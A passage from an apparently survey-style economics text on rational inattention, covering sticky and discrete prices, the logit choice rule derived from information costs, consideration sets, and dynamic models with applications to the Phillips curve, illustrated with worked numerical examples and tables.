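Shop prices often stay the same for weeks, then jump, then return to exactly the earlier value. In a 2016 paper, Matějka drops the assumption of normality that keeps Maćkowiak and Wiederholt's model from producing this pattern. He proves that if profit is quadratic in the price, with the same curvature in every state, the seller's prices are discrete unless the distribution of ideal prices is a mixture of normals. His computed solutions for other profit functions usually have discrete prices too.

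One of his examples is a seller who watches a competitor's price, which is between $10.00 and $29.90. If she uses all her attention to read the first digit, she mistakes a 1 for a 2 only 5 per cent of the time. If she also tries to read the second digit, she misreads the first more often, and each such error puts her estimate off by about $10. With little capacity, she may do better to ignore the second digit and set only two prices.

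The seller can still draw on many sources. She might look at several parts of her costs in turn but remember only whether the evidence so far points to a high or a low price. Once it points to a high price, only a clearly low figure changes her mind. This uses less capacity than remembering a separate conclusion about each part.

Such a seller can keep the same price when market conditions change, and can switch prices without any change in conditions. If she uses two prices equally often and market conditions are independent across days, her price stays the same from one day to the next half the time, even though her ideal price changes every day.

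The model can also produce temporary sales. Matějka argues that the seller loses more by misjudging demand when customers are very sensitive to price, or by misjudging her costs when they are low. Her ideal price is low in both cases, so she attends to them more closely, and her low prices vary more than her high ones. He cites data from a large American retailer, in which only 21 per cent of the prices that differed from the quarter's most common price were above it.

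Economists usually explain fixed prices by a cost of changing them, such as the cost of printing new menus. A firm with that cost waits until its price is far enough from the ideal, then moves to a new one. The simple version of this theory doesn't explain why a firm would return to exactly its old price. Other economists explain this by assuming that the firm chooses a short list of prices and pays to change the list, but not to move between prices on it. In Matějka's model, the seller chooses such a list even though there is no cost of changing prices.

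Price data alone cannot confirm his explanation, because limited attention among customers can have a similar effect. In *Rigid pricing and rationally inattentive consumer* (2015), Matějka studies a fully attentive seller whose customers have limited capacity to process prices. The seller responds less to changes in costs and sometimes also uses a finite set of prices.

The two theories of fixed prices have different implications for policy. Rapid price changes are wasteful in themselves if changing prices is costly, but do no direct harm if the cost is attention. High inflation may still force people to devote more attention to tracking prices, which Matějka and Sims point out is omitted from standard estimates of the cost of inflation. The attention theory also implies that the pattern of price changes should shift when a new policy alters the shocks firms face, whereas some other models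 assume a fixed frequency of price changes.

Fat-tailed shocks make rational inattention especially easy to confuse with a cost of adjustment. When Matějka and Sims solved their problem for a truncated Cauchy prior, the decision maker chose zero most of the time and reacted only to rare extreme values. Such a person may do nothing for a long time, then make a large change and soon reverse it. An economist who assumed a cost of adjustment would infer from the long pauses that the cost was high and from the quick reversal that it was low, although the model has no such cost.

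## Choosing from a finite menu: the logit result, 2008–2020

A firm can face both limited attention and a cost of adjustment. Woodford (2008), in *Inattention as a Source of Randomized Discrete Adjustment*, studied a firm that pays a fixed cost each time it reviews its price. A review reveals the ideal price, which the firm then charges. Without a review, it keeps its old price. The firm must decide whether a review is worth the cost using only limited information about how far its old price is from the ideal one.

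This is a choice from a menu of two, and the best signal simply tells the firm whether to review. Let L(x) be the gain from a review, net of its fixed cost, when the price is off by x. Let r(x) be the probability of a review in that state, and r̄ the overall probability. The exponential formula then becomes a rule about odds:

r(x)/(1 − r(x)) = [ r̄/(1 − r̄) ] · exp( L(x)/λ ).

A fully informed firm would review exactly when L(x) is positive. When information is costly, the firm is more likely to review the larger L(x) is, but the probability stays strictly between 0 and 1 for every price error unless the firm always or never reviews. Woodford also found that the firm never reviews if the average of exp(L(x)/λ) is at most 1, and always reviews if the average of exp(−L(x)/λ) is at most 1. These are the support conditions for a menu of two options.

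For example, suppose a wrong price loses the firm 3, a right price loses nothing and a review costs 1. The net gain from a review, L, is then 2 for a wrong price and −1 for a right one. If information costs 1 per bit, or λ = 1.44 per nat, exp(L/λ) is 4 for a wrong price and 0.5 for a right one. When a third of prices are wrong, the averages of exp(L/λ) and exp(−L/λ) are 1.67 and 1.42. Both exceed 1, so the firm reviews some of the time. The overall probability of a review is r̄ = 4/9, which gives odds of 4 to 5. Multiplying these odds by exp(L/λ) gives 16 to 5 for a wrong price and 2 to 5 for a right one, so the firm reviews 76 per cent of wrong prices and 29 per cent of right ones.

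A fully informed firm would behave in the same way if the cost of reviewing its price varied at random. In the example, the cost would have to be zero in 29 per cent of cases and above 3 in 24 per cent. But a random cost can explain any pattern in which larger losses make reviews more likely, while limited attention adds only one free parameter, λ. Limited attention also implies that a firm sometimes reviews a price that is already right. Woodford notes that economists who use random costs usually rule this out by assuming that the cost is never zero.

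The errors are also independent across firms. If several firms shared a signal, each would learn something about what the others were doing, which in Woodford's model uses capacity without helping the firm. Each firm's decision is therefore random, but in a large economy the share of firms that review their prices is predictable.

### A logit with shifted payoffs

Matějka and McKay solved the problem for any finite menu and any prior. They write the exponential formula as

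q(y|x) = exp( (U(x,y) + λ ln g(y))/λ ) / Σ exp( (U(x,z) + λ ln g(z))/λ ),

where the sum runs over all options z. This is a multinomial logit, the model that economists use most often for choices among several options, except that it adds λ ln g(y) to each payoff. The shift depends on the prior and on λ but not on the actual state. In the price example, it is 0.32 lower for a review than for no review, so the firm behaves like an ordinary logit chooser whose reviews cost 1.32 instead of 1.

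Economists already had two justifications for the ordinary logit. In the first, a person knows each option's value but adds a random taste to it. The logit follows if these random tastes are independent and have an extreme-value distribution. Matějka and McKay point out that nobody has given a clear economic or psychological reason for that distribution. The second comes from the psychologist Duncan Luce, who derived the logit in 1959 by assuming that the ratio of two options' choice probabilities does not depend on what else is on the menu.

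Rational inattention provides a third justification when the shifts are all equal, since adding the same amount to every payoff does not affect the choice probabilities. The shifts are equal when the options are interchangeable under the prior, meaning that swapping their labels leaves the prior unchanged. For example, an employer may have no reason yet to favour any of three job candidates. If the candidates are in fact worth 1, 0.5 and 0, and λ is 0.5, she picks them with probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 per cent.

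These percentages are the same whether candidates worth 1 are common or rare, as long as the prior treats all three alike, because she designs the test herself and adapts it to the prior. If the test were fixed, the prior would matter, because she would read the same result differently when good candidates were rare.

Matějka and McKay prove that if an option becomes better in some states and worse in none, a rationally inattentive person never chooses it less often. This can fail when the person has a fixed signal instead of choosing her information, as they show with an example that has two equally likely states. Option 1's payoff is −2 in the first state and 4 in the second, while option 2's is 0 in the first and −2 in the second. The signal is option 2's payoff plus noise of less than 1 in either direction, so it reveals the state, and she chooses option 2 half the time. If option 2's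 payoff in the second state rises from −2 to 0, the signal no longer carries information about the state. She then always chooses option 1, because its average payoff is 1 and option 2's is 0.

### Two buses and a train

In 1960 the economist Gerard Debreu criticised Luce's assumption with an example that became famous in a version about buses. A commuter is indifferent between a bus and a train and takes each half the time. The bus company then adds a second bus that differs only in colour. Under Luce's assumption, the probabilities of choosing the first bus and the train must stay equal, so the logit gives each of the three vehicles a probability of 1/3. But the commuter has no new way to travel, so she should still take the train half the time.

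A rationally inattentive commuter who knows beforehand that two options always have the same payoff treats them as one, even if she does not know what that payoff is. Adding the duplicate leaves the probability of every other option unchanged, and any split of the duplicates' combined probability between them is optimal. Zhu needs a unique solution to estimate preferences and therefore assumes there are no duplicates.

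Buses may also be similar without being identical. In Matějka and McKay's commuter example, suppose a fast bus is worth 1, a slow one 0 and the train 0.5, so that all three have the same average payoff. The correlation between the buses' speeds determines how often she rides a bus:

| Correlation | Takes a bus if information is free | Takes a bus at λ = 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 87.5% | 100% |
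| 0 | 75% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 65% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

With free information, she takes a bus whenever at least one is fast, which happens less often when the two tend to be fast or slow together. When information is costly, she devotes more of her attention to choosing between the buses and less to comparing them with the train. At λ = 0.4, she ignores the train completely when the correlation between the buses' speeds is −0.31 or lower, even though at −0.31 there is a 17 per cent chance that both buses are slow and the train is the best choice.

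### Adding an option can help another

In random-utility models, including the ordinary logit, adding an option cannot make an existing option more likely to be chosen. Each time the person chooses, her tastes rank all the options, and the new one either ranks first or leaves her choice unchanged. Economists call this property regularity, and Matějka and McKay show that choices under rational inattention can violate it.

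Suppose there are two states, the first with probability 0.75, and λ is 0.5. Option 1 pays 0 in the first state and 1 in the second, while option 2 pays 0.5 in both. The support condition for option 1 has a value of 0.96, so the decision maker learns nothing and always takes option 2. Now add option 3, which pays 1 in the first state and −1 in the second. She then drops option 2 and takes option 3 with probability 72 per cent and option 1 with probability 28 per cent.

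Option 3 makes it worthwhile to learn about the state, because it is the best choice in the first state and a serious mistake in the second. Once she has evidence for the second state, option 1 is her best choice. No random-utility model can account for her choices from both menus.

### Two weaker independence conditions

Although Luce's condition fails, two weaker versions of it hold as long as the prior and the menu of actions stay the same. Matějka and McKay illustrate them with three actions that lead to different prizes in three states:

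| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State 1 | mug | mug | nothing |
| State 2 | pen | pen | t-shirt |
| State 3 | nothing | pen | t-shirt |

Under the first condition, if two actions each lead to the same prize in one state as in another, the ratio of their probabilities must be the same in both states. Action 2 leads to a pen and action 3 to a t-shirt in both state 2 and state 3, so the ratio of their probabilities cannot differ between those states, whatever happens to action 1.

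The second condition applies when two actions lead to the same prize. The ratio of their choice probabilities may differ from one, but it cannot depend on what the prize is or on the other actions. For example, if actions 1 and 2 both lead to a mug in state 1 and to a pen in state 2, the ratio must be the same in both states. Under the logit formula, this ratio is g(1)/g(2).

Luce's original condition would also require actions 1 and 2 to have the same choice probability relative to action 3 in state 2, since both lead to a pen. Rational inattention allows one to be more likely than the other because it looked better beforehand.

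If a person chooses at least three actions with positive probability, the two conditions hold exactly when some set of payoffs and weights fits the shifted logit. An observer can therefore test the formula without knowing the payoffs or the prior. Testing whether the weights are optimal for the person's prior also requires the support condition.

### Which options she never chooses

Many models of limited attention assume that people first narrow the menu to a shortlist, the consideration set, and then choose from it. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019), in *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets, and Stochastic Choice*, derive the shortlist from the cost of information instead. The person knows about every option but finds some not worth examining, and the support condition identifies which ones.

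Dean works through a case in which exactly one of several goods is of high quality. Number the goods so that the one most likely to be good comes first, and let m(i) be the prior probability that good i is the high-quality one. Let d be exp(1/λ) − 1 when the good one is worth 1 more than the rest. If she considers the first K goods, and S is the sum of their prior probabilities, the support condition reduces to a cut-off of S/(K + d). Every good on the shortlist must have a prior above the cut-off, and every other good must have a prior at or below it. The probability of choosing good i is then

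g(i) = ( m(i)(K + d)/S − 1 )/d.

Suppose the five goods have the priors in the table and exp(1/λ) is 5, so λ is 0.62 and d is 4. With only the first good on the shortlist, the cut-off is 0.4/5 = 0.08. The second good's prior is above that, so she must add it. With two goods, the cut-off is 0.117, and the third good also qualifies. With three, the cut-off is 0.121, and neither of the remaining two goods qualifies.

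| Good | Prior | How often she chooses it | How often she finds it if it is the good one | Support condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.40 | 57% | 87% | 1 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 37% | 74% | 1 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 6% | 24% | 1 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |

Whichever good she chooses, she is 61 per cent sure that it is the right one, even when it is good 3, which she rarely chooses. She learns nothing about goods 4 and 5, whose probabilities stay at 0.10 and 0.05 after every choice. Good 4 joins the shortlist when λ falls below 0.53, and good 5 when it falls below 0.36.

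For a given shortlist, the conditions are linear in the prior, so all the priors that lead to it are easy to describe. Here, she considers exactly the first three goods when each of them has a probability above a seventh of their combined probability and each of the other two has a probability at or below that threshold.

In this example, an economist could rank the goods one at a time by their priors. Caplin and colleagues show that in richer problems the shortlist depends on how the options fit together. An example from Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2017), in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, has three equally likely states and λ = 1:

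| Option | Payoffs in the three states | Chosen from options 1–3 | Chosen from all four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2, 3, 3 | 71% | 0 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3, 1, 3 | 29% | 51% |
| 4 | 2, 4, 2 | not available | 49% |

When all four options are available, the decision maker never chooses option 1, even though no other option has a higher average payoff. Option 4 is best in the second state, and option 3 is at least as good as any other in the first and third, so together they make option 1 unnecessary. The support condition for option 1 has a value of 0.90. The example also violates regularity, because adding option 4 makes the decision maker more likely to choose option 3.

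Option 2 is worse than option 1 in every state. With mutual-information costs, a person never chooses such an option from a menu that includes the better one, because she could always choose the better one instead without changing what she learns.

### Choosing beliefs instead of a channel

The methods so far solve for the channel, or for the marginal that determines it. In *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy*, Caplin and Dean (2013) instead have the decision maker choose the posteriors and the probability of each, subject only to the constraint that the posteriors, weighted by these probabilities, average to the prior.

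The decision maker's beliefs after learning and her choice probabilities in each state contain the same information. In an example from *Rationally Inattentive Behavior* (Caplin, Dean and Leahy, 2017), two states are equally likely. With probability 0.25 the decision maker becomes 80 per cent sure of state 1 and takes action a, and with probability 0.75 her belief in state 1 falls to 40 per cent and she takes action b. By Bayes's rule, she takes action a with probability 0.4 in state 1 and 0.1 in state 2. Entropy falls by 0.091 bits on average.

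The net value of a belief is the expected payoff from the best action under that belief, plus λ times the belief's entropy. The decision-maker's objective is the average net value of her posteriors minus λ times the entropy of her prior. Her prior is fixed, so the best posteriors are those that maximise the average net value.

With two states, the problem can be drawn on a graph with the probability of one state on the horizontal axis and net value on the vertical axis. If she uses two posteriors, her average net value is the height, at her prior, of the straight line between their points on the net-value curve. She therefore looks for the line that is highest at her prior. Doing this for every prior traces out the concave envelope, which is the lowest concave curve that never falls below the net-value curve. If the envelope is above the net-value curve at her prior, she learns, and her posteriors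 are the two ends of the straight stretch of envelope there. Otherwise, she learns nothing.

In the price example, let b be the firm's belief that its price is wrong. A review is worth 3b − 1 and no review is worth 0. Since information costs 1 per bit, the net value is

max( 0, 3b − 1 ) + H(b),

where H(b) is the entropy of the belief in bits. The curve has two humps that meet in a kink at b = 1/3, where the firm is indifferent. One straight line touches both humps, at b = 1/7 and b = 4/7. At a prior of 1/3 the line has a height of 1.084 and the curve a height of 0.918, so the firm gains 0.166 from information. The prior is 4/9 of the way from 1/7 to 4/7, so the firm reviews with probability 4/9, as before.

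A rule from Dean also gives these two posteriors without a drawing. In each state, the posterior probability of that state after an action, divided by exp(U/λ), must be the same for every action in use. If b₁ is the belief that the price is wrong after a signal to review, and b₀ is that belief after the other signal, the rule gives b₁/4 = b₀ for a wrong price and (1 − b₁)/0.5 = 1 − b₀ for a right one. Neither equation contains the prior, and their solution is b₁ = 4/7 and b₀ = 1/7.

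### Posteriors that stay fixed

In the guessing example, the posteriors stayed the same when the prior changed because the net-value curve and the line that touches both its humps did not move. The curve keeps its shape because the entropy of a posterior does not depend on what the firm believed earlier. As long as the prior lies between 1/7 and 4/7, the firm keeps the same two posteriors and only changes how often it ends up with each.

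| Share of prices that are wrong | How often the firm reviews | Reviews if the price is wrong | Reviews if the price is right | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/7 or less | never | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 13% | 38% | 7% | 0.08 |
| 1/3 | 44% | 76% | 29% | 0.15 |
| 0.50 | 83% | 95% | 71% | 0.08 |
| 4/7 or more | always | 100% | 100% | 0 |

For any prior between the cut-offs, the firm finds a wrong price in 57 per cent of its reviews. An auditor who saw only the results of the reviews could not tell whether 20 or 50 per cent of the firm's prices were wrong.

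With more than two states, a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent replaces the line. A set of optimal posteriors stays optimal for every prior that is an average of those posteriors.

Mutual information shares this property with any cost that is the expected change in a convex function T of beliefs, as long as T is the same for every prior. Caplin and colleagues call such a cost uniformly posterior-separable. If T changes with the prior, the net-value curve can change shape and the posteriors can move.

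Caplin and colleagues prove that mutual information is the only uniformly posterior-separable cost with a property they call invariance under compression. Suppose action A pays 10 in state 1, action B pays 10 in state 2, and the states are equally likely. Now split state 2 into two states with probabilities 0.2 and 0.3 and the same payoffs as before. With mutual-information costs, behaviour does not change, and the decision maker is as likely to choose A by mistake in one of the new states as in the other. With some other costs, the split could make the problem harder or easier.

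### What choices under one prior can reveal

Woodford's remark about random review costs turns out to hold much more widely. Fosgerau and colleagues start from a random-utility model in which a person adds a random taste to the value v(y) of each option. Let W(v) be the average value of the option she likes best, including her taste for it. They define a generalised entropy for choice probabilities q as the smallest value of

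W(v) − Σ q(y) v(y)

over all possible v. If the tastes have the extreme-value distribution that leads to the logit, this is Shannon's entropy, apart from a constant. Other taste distributions give other entropies.

They then define the cost of information as the generalised entropy of the overall choice probabilities, g, minus the entropy of the choice probabilities in each state, averaged across states. With Shannon's entropy, this cost is mutual information. With any other generalised entropy, the inattentive person chooses exactly as the corresponding random-utility model predicts when a constant is added to each option's payoff. The constants depend on g and are minus infinity for options outside the consideration set.

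Conversely, for any random-utility model of this kind and any distribution of payoffs, some information cost produces the same choices. The published version, *Discrete choice and rational inattention* (2020), states that the equivalence holds "for one given prior over states".

One example is the nested logit, which sorts options into groups of close substitutes. With a nesting parameter of 0.5 for each group, the cost equals the information the choice reveals about which group is best, plus half the further information about the choice within the group. Fosgerau and colleagues compare this to a shopper who looks at one vegetable and learns something about the freshness of them all. In their computed example, five options have independent values distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. With mutual-information costs, the person finds the best option 28 per cent of the time. With the nested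 cost, and three options in one group and two in the other, she finds it 36 per cent of the time. The nested cost is never higher than mutual information and is usually lower, so grouping alone does not explain the difference.

The nested cost also depends on which options the beliefs lead to. The cost of the same two posteriors is half as large when they lead to two options in the same group as when they lead to options in different groups. A cost based only on beliefs, as in the concave-envelope method, cannot vary in this way.

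Because of this equivalence, an economist who sees choices under only one prior cannot tell whether they vary because of tastes or limited attention. In the price example, an economist who saw the firm's choices when a third of prices were wrong could fit an ordinary logit perfectly by adding a constant dislike of reviews. Suppose the share of wrong prices then rises to half. If the dislike is a fixed taste, the firm still reviews 76 per cent of wrong prices and 29 per cent of right ones, or 52 per cent overall. If the cause is limited attention, it reviews 95 per cent of wrong prices and 71 per cent of right ones, or 83 per cent overall.

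Zhu found the same problem in an experiment calibrated to Canadian travel data. A logit that assumes full information fitted the choices about as well as rational inattention did, but it gave less accurate estimates of preferences over uncertain travel times and of how people respond when journeys become shorter. The experiment shows that these errors can arise if travellers are rationally inattentive, but it is not evidence that they are.

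Even an economist who knows that the cause is limited attention needs to observe the state as well as the choice to find the cost function. Caplin and colleagues give the example of a researcher who knows whether a displayed price includes sales tax when many shoppers do not. The economist can then calculate the posteriors from the prior and the choice probabilities in each state. If she also knows the payoffs, a single decision problem can be enough to reject the mutual-information cost function, because one value of λ has to explain the behaviour in every state.

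It can't be enough to confirm it. In the price example, replace the expected fall in entropy with the expected change in

T(b) = (49/27)(3b² − b³),

which is also convex for beliefs between 0 and 1. The line that touches both humps of the new net-value curve again does so at 1/7 and 4/7, so the firm makes exactly the same choices as before. It does so at every prior, because both costs keep the posteriors fixed.

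When the stakes double, the firm behaves differently under the two costs. Suppose a wrong price loses 6, a review costs 2 and a third of prices are wrong. With mutual-information costs, the firm's posterior probability that a price is wrong is either 1/21 or 16/21. With the other cost, the firm learns exactly which prices are wrong and reviews only those. An economist trying to find the cost function therefore has to vary the payoffs, because varying only the prior in this problem would not reveal the difference.

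## Repeated decisions about a changing state, 2003–2024

The firm in the review example started every decision with the same prior. A firm that sets prices every month starts with what it remembers from earlier months, which becomes less reliable as conditions change. Each month's posterior, adjusted for expected changes in the state, becomes the next month's prior. Information therefore improves the current month's decision and leaves less to learn the next month.

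Sims posed this problem in 2003 and solved it numerically. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt found an exact solution in 2009 for the simplest kind of changing state.

### A state that drifts

Suppose a manager's ideal log price follows a first-order autoregressive process,

xₜ = ρxₜ₋₁ + uₜ,

where the shocks uₜ are independent and normal with variance s². Her loss is the squared error, and she can process κ bits per period.

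Let D be the variance of her posterior. By the next period, her prior variance is ρ²D + s². Processing κ bits divides it by 2^(2κ), and in a steady state this brings it back to D. So D = (ρ²D + s²)/2^(2κ), which gives

D = s²/(2^(2κ) − ρ²).

She could not do better by saving capacity in some periods to use in others. Information in each period is half the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of prior to posterior variance. Over many periods, we can pair each posterior variance Dₜ with the prior variance that follows it, so average information is the average of ½ log₂(ρ² + s²/Dₜ). This expression is convex in Dₜ, so a plan with a fluctuating posterior variance uses more information than a steady plan with the same average loss.

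For example, let ρ = 0.9, s² = 0.19 and κ = 0.5 bits. The ideal price then has a long-run variance of 1, and D = 0.19/1.19 = 0.16. Each period the shock raises the variance of her estimation error from 0.16 to 0.32, and half a bit of information brings it back to 0.16. If she forgot everything between periods, half a bit would leave a variance of 0.5, and she would need 1.32 bits per period to reach 0.16.

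Her signal is the current ideal price plus independent noise with variance 0.32. Each period she moves her estimate halfway toward the signal, which on average removes half of the remaining error.

| Periods since a shock of 1 | Ideal price | Her price, on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

Her price keeps rising for two periods after the shock, although the ideal price is already falling.

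### What information is worth tomorrow

If information costs λ per nat and she discounts the next period by a factor β, her steady-state variance satisfies

λ/(2D) = 1 + βρ²λ/(2P), where P = ρ²D + s².

The left-hand side is the marginal cost of reducing D. On the right, the 1 is the reduction in today's loss, and the second term is what she saves on information tomorrow because she starts with a more precise prior. Without the second term, D would be λ/2, as in the static problem.

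At λ = 0.5 and β = 0.95, a manager who ignores future periods keeps her posterior variance at 0.25, while one who considers them reduces it to 0.155. The second manager processes more information each period, 0.51 bits instead of 0.33, but her average loss plus information cost is lower, at 0.333 instead of 0.363.

Persistence also means that she keeps learning at higher values of λ. With a long-run variance of 1, a manager who decides once stops learning when λ reaches 2. With repeated decisions, the cut-off is 2/(1 − βρ²), or about 8.7.

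### Signals about the future

In a first-order autoregressive process, the best forecast of every future value is proportional to the current value, so a signal that is good for today's decision is equally good for tomorrow's. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2018), in *Dynamic Rational Inattention*, studied processes without this property, in which the ideal action can depend on several of its own past values and several past shocks.

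They proved that the decision maker learns only about the current ideal action and the variables that help to predict future ones. She needs only one signal, a weighted sum of these variables plus noise. To see why, suppose she used several signals about different combinations of the variables. She could rearrange them so that only one included the newest shock. The others would be about the past alone, so she could have received them earlier and used them in more decisions, without processing any more information.

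The signal usually gives some weight to terms that matter only for forecasting. In a second-order process, for example, it includes last period's ideal action even though that has no direct effect on today's loss. A signal about today's ideal action alone is best for today's decision, so adding a little weight on another term reduces today's accuracy only to second order, while it improves tomorrow's prior to first order.

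In an example from Sims, a monopolist's ideal price is the sum of two independent components, each with a variance of about 1. After one period, 95 per cent of a deviation remains in the first component and 40 per cent in the second. Afrouzi and Yang (2021), in *Dynamic Rational Inattention and the Phillips Curve*, computed the solution for β = 0.9 and an information cost equal to λ = 2 in the present notation. Their prior and posterior variances imply a signal that gives the persistent component 1.37 times the weight of the other. Although the current ideal price depends only on the sum, the persistent component gets more weight because information about it stays useful for longer.

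The weight on forecasting approaches zero as capacity grows very large. The decision maker then enters each period knowing the past almost perfectly and has little left to learn except the newest shock.

Maćkowiak and colleagues proved that one signal is enough when a single series of shocks drives the ideal action. When the ideal action has two components driven by separate shocks, they proved only that two signals are enough, although one was enough in all their numerical solutions. Afrouzi and Yang resolved this by proving that the number of signals never exceeds the number of actions, so someone who sets one price needs at most one signal.

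### Sticky prices and early hiring

Maćkowiak and colleagues first applied their result to a model that Woodford published in 2002, in which firms see total spending in the economy with some noise. In the model, 90 per cent of one period's growth in spending carries over to the next. Firms that choose their own signal therefore learn about the sum of the current level of spending and 0.89 times its latest change. When they process the same amount of information as in Woodford's model and do not care about each other's prices, the variance of output falls by 60 per cent.

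The chosen signal reacts almost twice as strongly to a new shock, so prices respond faster at first and output moves less. But the signal is also noisier, so firms take longer to finish adjusting, and the smaller effect on output lasts longer.

The difference between the two models is small at Woodford's own parameter values, where firms mainly want to keep their prices close to each other's. Ideal prices then move less after a shock and are easier to track, so firms lose little by using a slightly inefficient signal. The 60 per cent figure therefore shows how much the choice of signal can matter, but it is a poor guide to the effect in the model Woodford preferred.

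The second application concerns news about future productivity, such as a successful research project that will take time to affect production. In standard models, good news makes households feel richer, so they work less and output falls until productivity improves. Maćkowiak and colleagues studied firms that can learn about productivity changes eight periods in advance. Fully informed firms hire no extra workers until the ninth period. Inattentive firms start hiring immediately, because their signal combines current and future productivity and they do not try to separate the two. In the example, inattention reduces profits by only 0.01 per cent of the wage bill per period.

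The model assumes that households can't save, which removes the fall in labour supply that makes news shocks hard to explain. The paper leaves open whether early hiring would outweigh that fall in a standard model.

### Many states at once

A firm or household may have several actions and dozens of relevant variables. Let Vₜ be the posterior covariance matrix and Pₜ the prior one. If the variables follow xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + uₜ₊₁, and the shocks have covariance matrix S, then

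Pₜ₊₁ = AVₜA′ + S.

With a loss matrix W, the decision maker minimises the discounted sum of

tr(WVₜ) + (λ/2)( ln det Pₜ − ln det Vₜ ),

subject to the no-forgetting constraint that Pₜ − Vₜ is positive semidefinite. In one period, reverse water-filling solves this problem. Over time, each choice of Vₜ also changes the next prior.

The problem is convex as long as β is at most 1, because the convex term −ln det Vₜ then outweighs ln det Pₜ₊₁, which is concave in Vₜ. Miao, Wu and Young (2022), in *Multivariate Rational Inattention*, use this convexity to turn the problem into a series of semidefinite programs, which are optimisation problems over matrices that standard software can solve reliably.

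The software cannot recognise that the difference between the two logarithms is convex, so they rewrite it. If S has an inverse,

ln det(AVA′ + S) − ln det V = ln det S − ln det( (V⁻¹ + A′S⁻¹A)⁻¹ ).

They then introduce a new matrix Π and require it to be no larger than the matrix inside the last determinant. Minimising −ln det Π makes Π as large as possible, so it equals that matrix at the optimum. The requirement can be written as the condition that a larger matrix, linear in V and Π, is positive semidefinite. The software can handle both this condition and the −ln det Π objective.

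This approach requires information to have a cost. Miao and colleagues show that if there is instead a separate capacity limit in each period, the set of feasible plans may not be convex when there are several states, so a plan that satisfies the first-order conditions may not be optimal. This problem does not arise with one state or when the analyst looks only for the best steady state.

Afrouzi and Yang work directly with the first-order conditions on the posterior covariance. They define a matrix Bₜ that measures the benefit of lower uncertainty, including its benefit in later periods. Given Bₜ, the best posterior comes from ordinary reverse water-filling, with Pₜ as the prior covariance and Bₜ in place of W. The benefit matrix satisfies

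Bₜ = W + βA′P^(−½) min( P^½Bₜ₊₁P^½, λ/2 ) P^(−½)A,

where P is the next prior and the minimum applies to each eigenvalue. If the decision maker will learn about some combination of variables tomorrow anyway, knowing more about it today saves her the cost of learning it then. If she will not, knowing more today directly reduces her later errors. The minimum selects whichever value applies.

Afrouzi and Yang calculate the benefits backwards in time and the priors forwards, and repeat until the two agree. For Sims's two-component example, this took 0.63 milliseconds, starting from an arbitrary prior. In an earlier draft, Miao and colleagues reported 1,080 seconds for a method that approximates the value of every possible prior. The two times come from different computers, but that can't explain such a large gap. The published version of the Miao paper also includes a method based on first-order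 conditions.

### After a change in monetary policy

Speed matters because many economic questions are about how people adjust after a change. Miao and colleagues show that, with one variable, the decision maker has a target variance for her beliefs. If her variance is above the target, she immediately acquires enough information to reach it, and if it is below, she acquires nothing until new shocks raise it above the target.

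Afrouzi and Yang use this rule to study the Phillips curve, the relationship between inflation and output. In their model, firms track total spending, which follows a random walk. If the target variance is D and the prior variance is P, inflation equals (P/D − 1) times output's deviation from normal. When P is below D, firms ignore spending and inflation does not respond.

A central bank that stabilises spending more firmly makes shocks smaller. Firms then give them less attention, which flattens the Phillips curve. In a larger model calibrated to American data from 1983 to 2007, this mechanism explains a fall of up to 75 per cent in the curve's slope after the late 1970s, when monetary policy became stricter.

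If policy instead becomes looser, firms are suddenly more certain than their new target requires, so they may stop paying attention for a while. Afrouzi and Yang conclude that the Phillips curve becomes completely flat before it becomes steeper. Their formulas imply this only if the policy change is large enough, as an example with λ = 2 and β close to 1 shows.

| Standard deviation of shocks | Target variance | Long-run slope |
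| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 0.095 | 0.105 |
| 0.11 | 0.104 | 0.116 |
| 0.20 | 0.181 | 0.221 |

If the standard deviation rises from 0.10 to 0.20, firms ignore spending for two periods. If it rises only to 0.11, a single new shock pushes their variance above the new target. The slope falls to 0.03 for one period but never reaches zero.

### Approximating nonlinear models

In most economic models, payoffs aren't quadratic and actions affect the future state. A household that consumes more today, for example, has less capital tomorrow. In *Linear quadratic approximation of rationally inattentive control problems*, Miao and Zhang (2024) extend the covariance methods to such models by approximating them near a steady state without shocks.

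Simplifying the problem by replacing the payoff with a quadratic function and the constraint with a linear one can fail badly, because it ignores the curvature of the constraint. Miao and Zhang show this in a growth model with log utility, where the exact solution under full information is to consume a fixed share of output. A temporary rise in productivity therefore raises consumption temporarily. Under the approximation, consumption follows a random walk, so the same temporary shock raises it permanently.

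Their method instead multiplies the constraint by its steady-state Lagrange multiplier, adds it to the payoff, and takes a quadratic approximation of the sum. Under full information, this gives the correct linear approximation to behaviour. The last step is to choose the best posterior covariance with the methods above.

In one application, a planner chooses consumption, work and how intensively to use capital. A shock that makes people want to consume more normally reduces investment. At λ = 0.002, the planner's single signal gives this shock a weight of 0.30 and productivity a weight of 0.95, so she partly mistakes the shock for higher productivity, and investment rises with consumption. This also requires that she can use capital more intensively, since otherwise output would not rise enough to allow both increases. At λ = 0.0005, she uses two signals and behaves more like a fully informed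 planner.

Under this approximation, the planner acts on her best estimate of the state and ignores how uncertain it is, a property called certainty equivalence. Miao and Zhang therefore warn against using the method to compare welfare across environments with different risks or to study risk premiums. The approximation also removes the precautionary saving that Sims found and, like other quadratic approximations, is least reliable when errors are large.

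The modeller also has to decide which variables the planner controls directly. With limited attention, it matters whether the planner chooses consumption and lets investment adjust, or the reverse, because she always knows the variable she sets and her mistakes show up in the other. Under full information, the choice makes no difference.

### Dynamic logit

*Rational Inattention Dynamics* (Steiner, Stewart and Matějka, 2017) extended the static logit result to repeated choices from a finite menu of actions. Let h be the list of a person's past actions and x the current state, and suppose for simplicity that x contains everything needed to predict future states. In each period she receives U(x,y) and loses λ per nat of new information.

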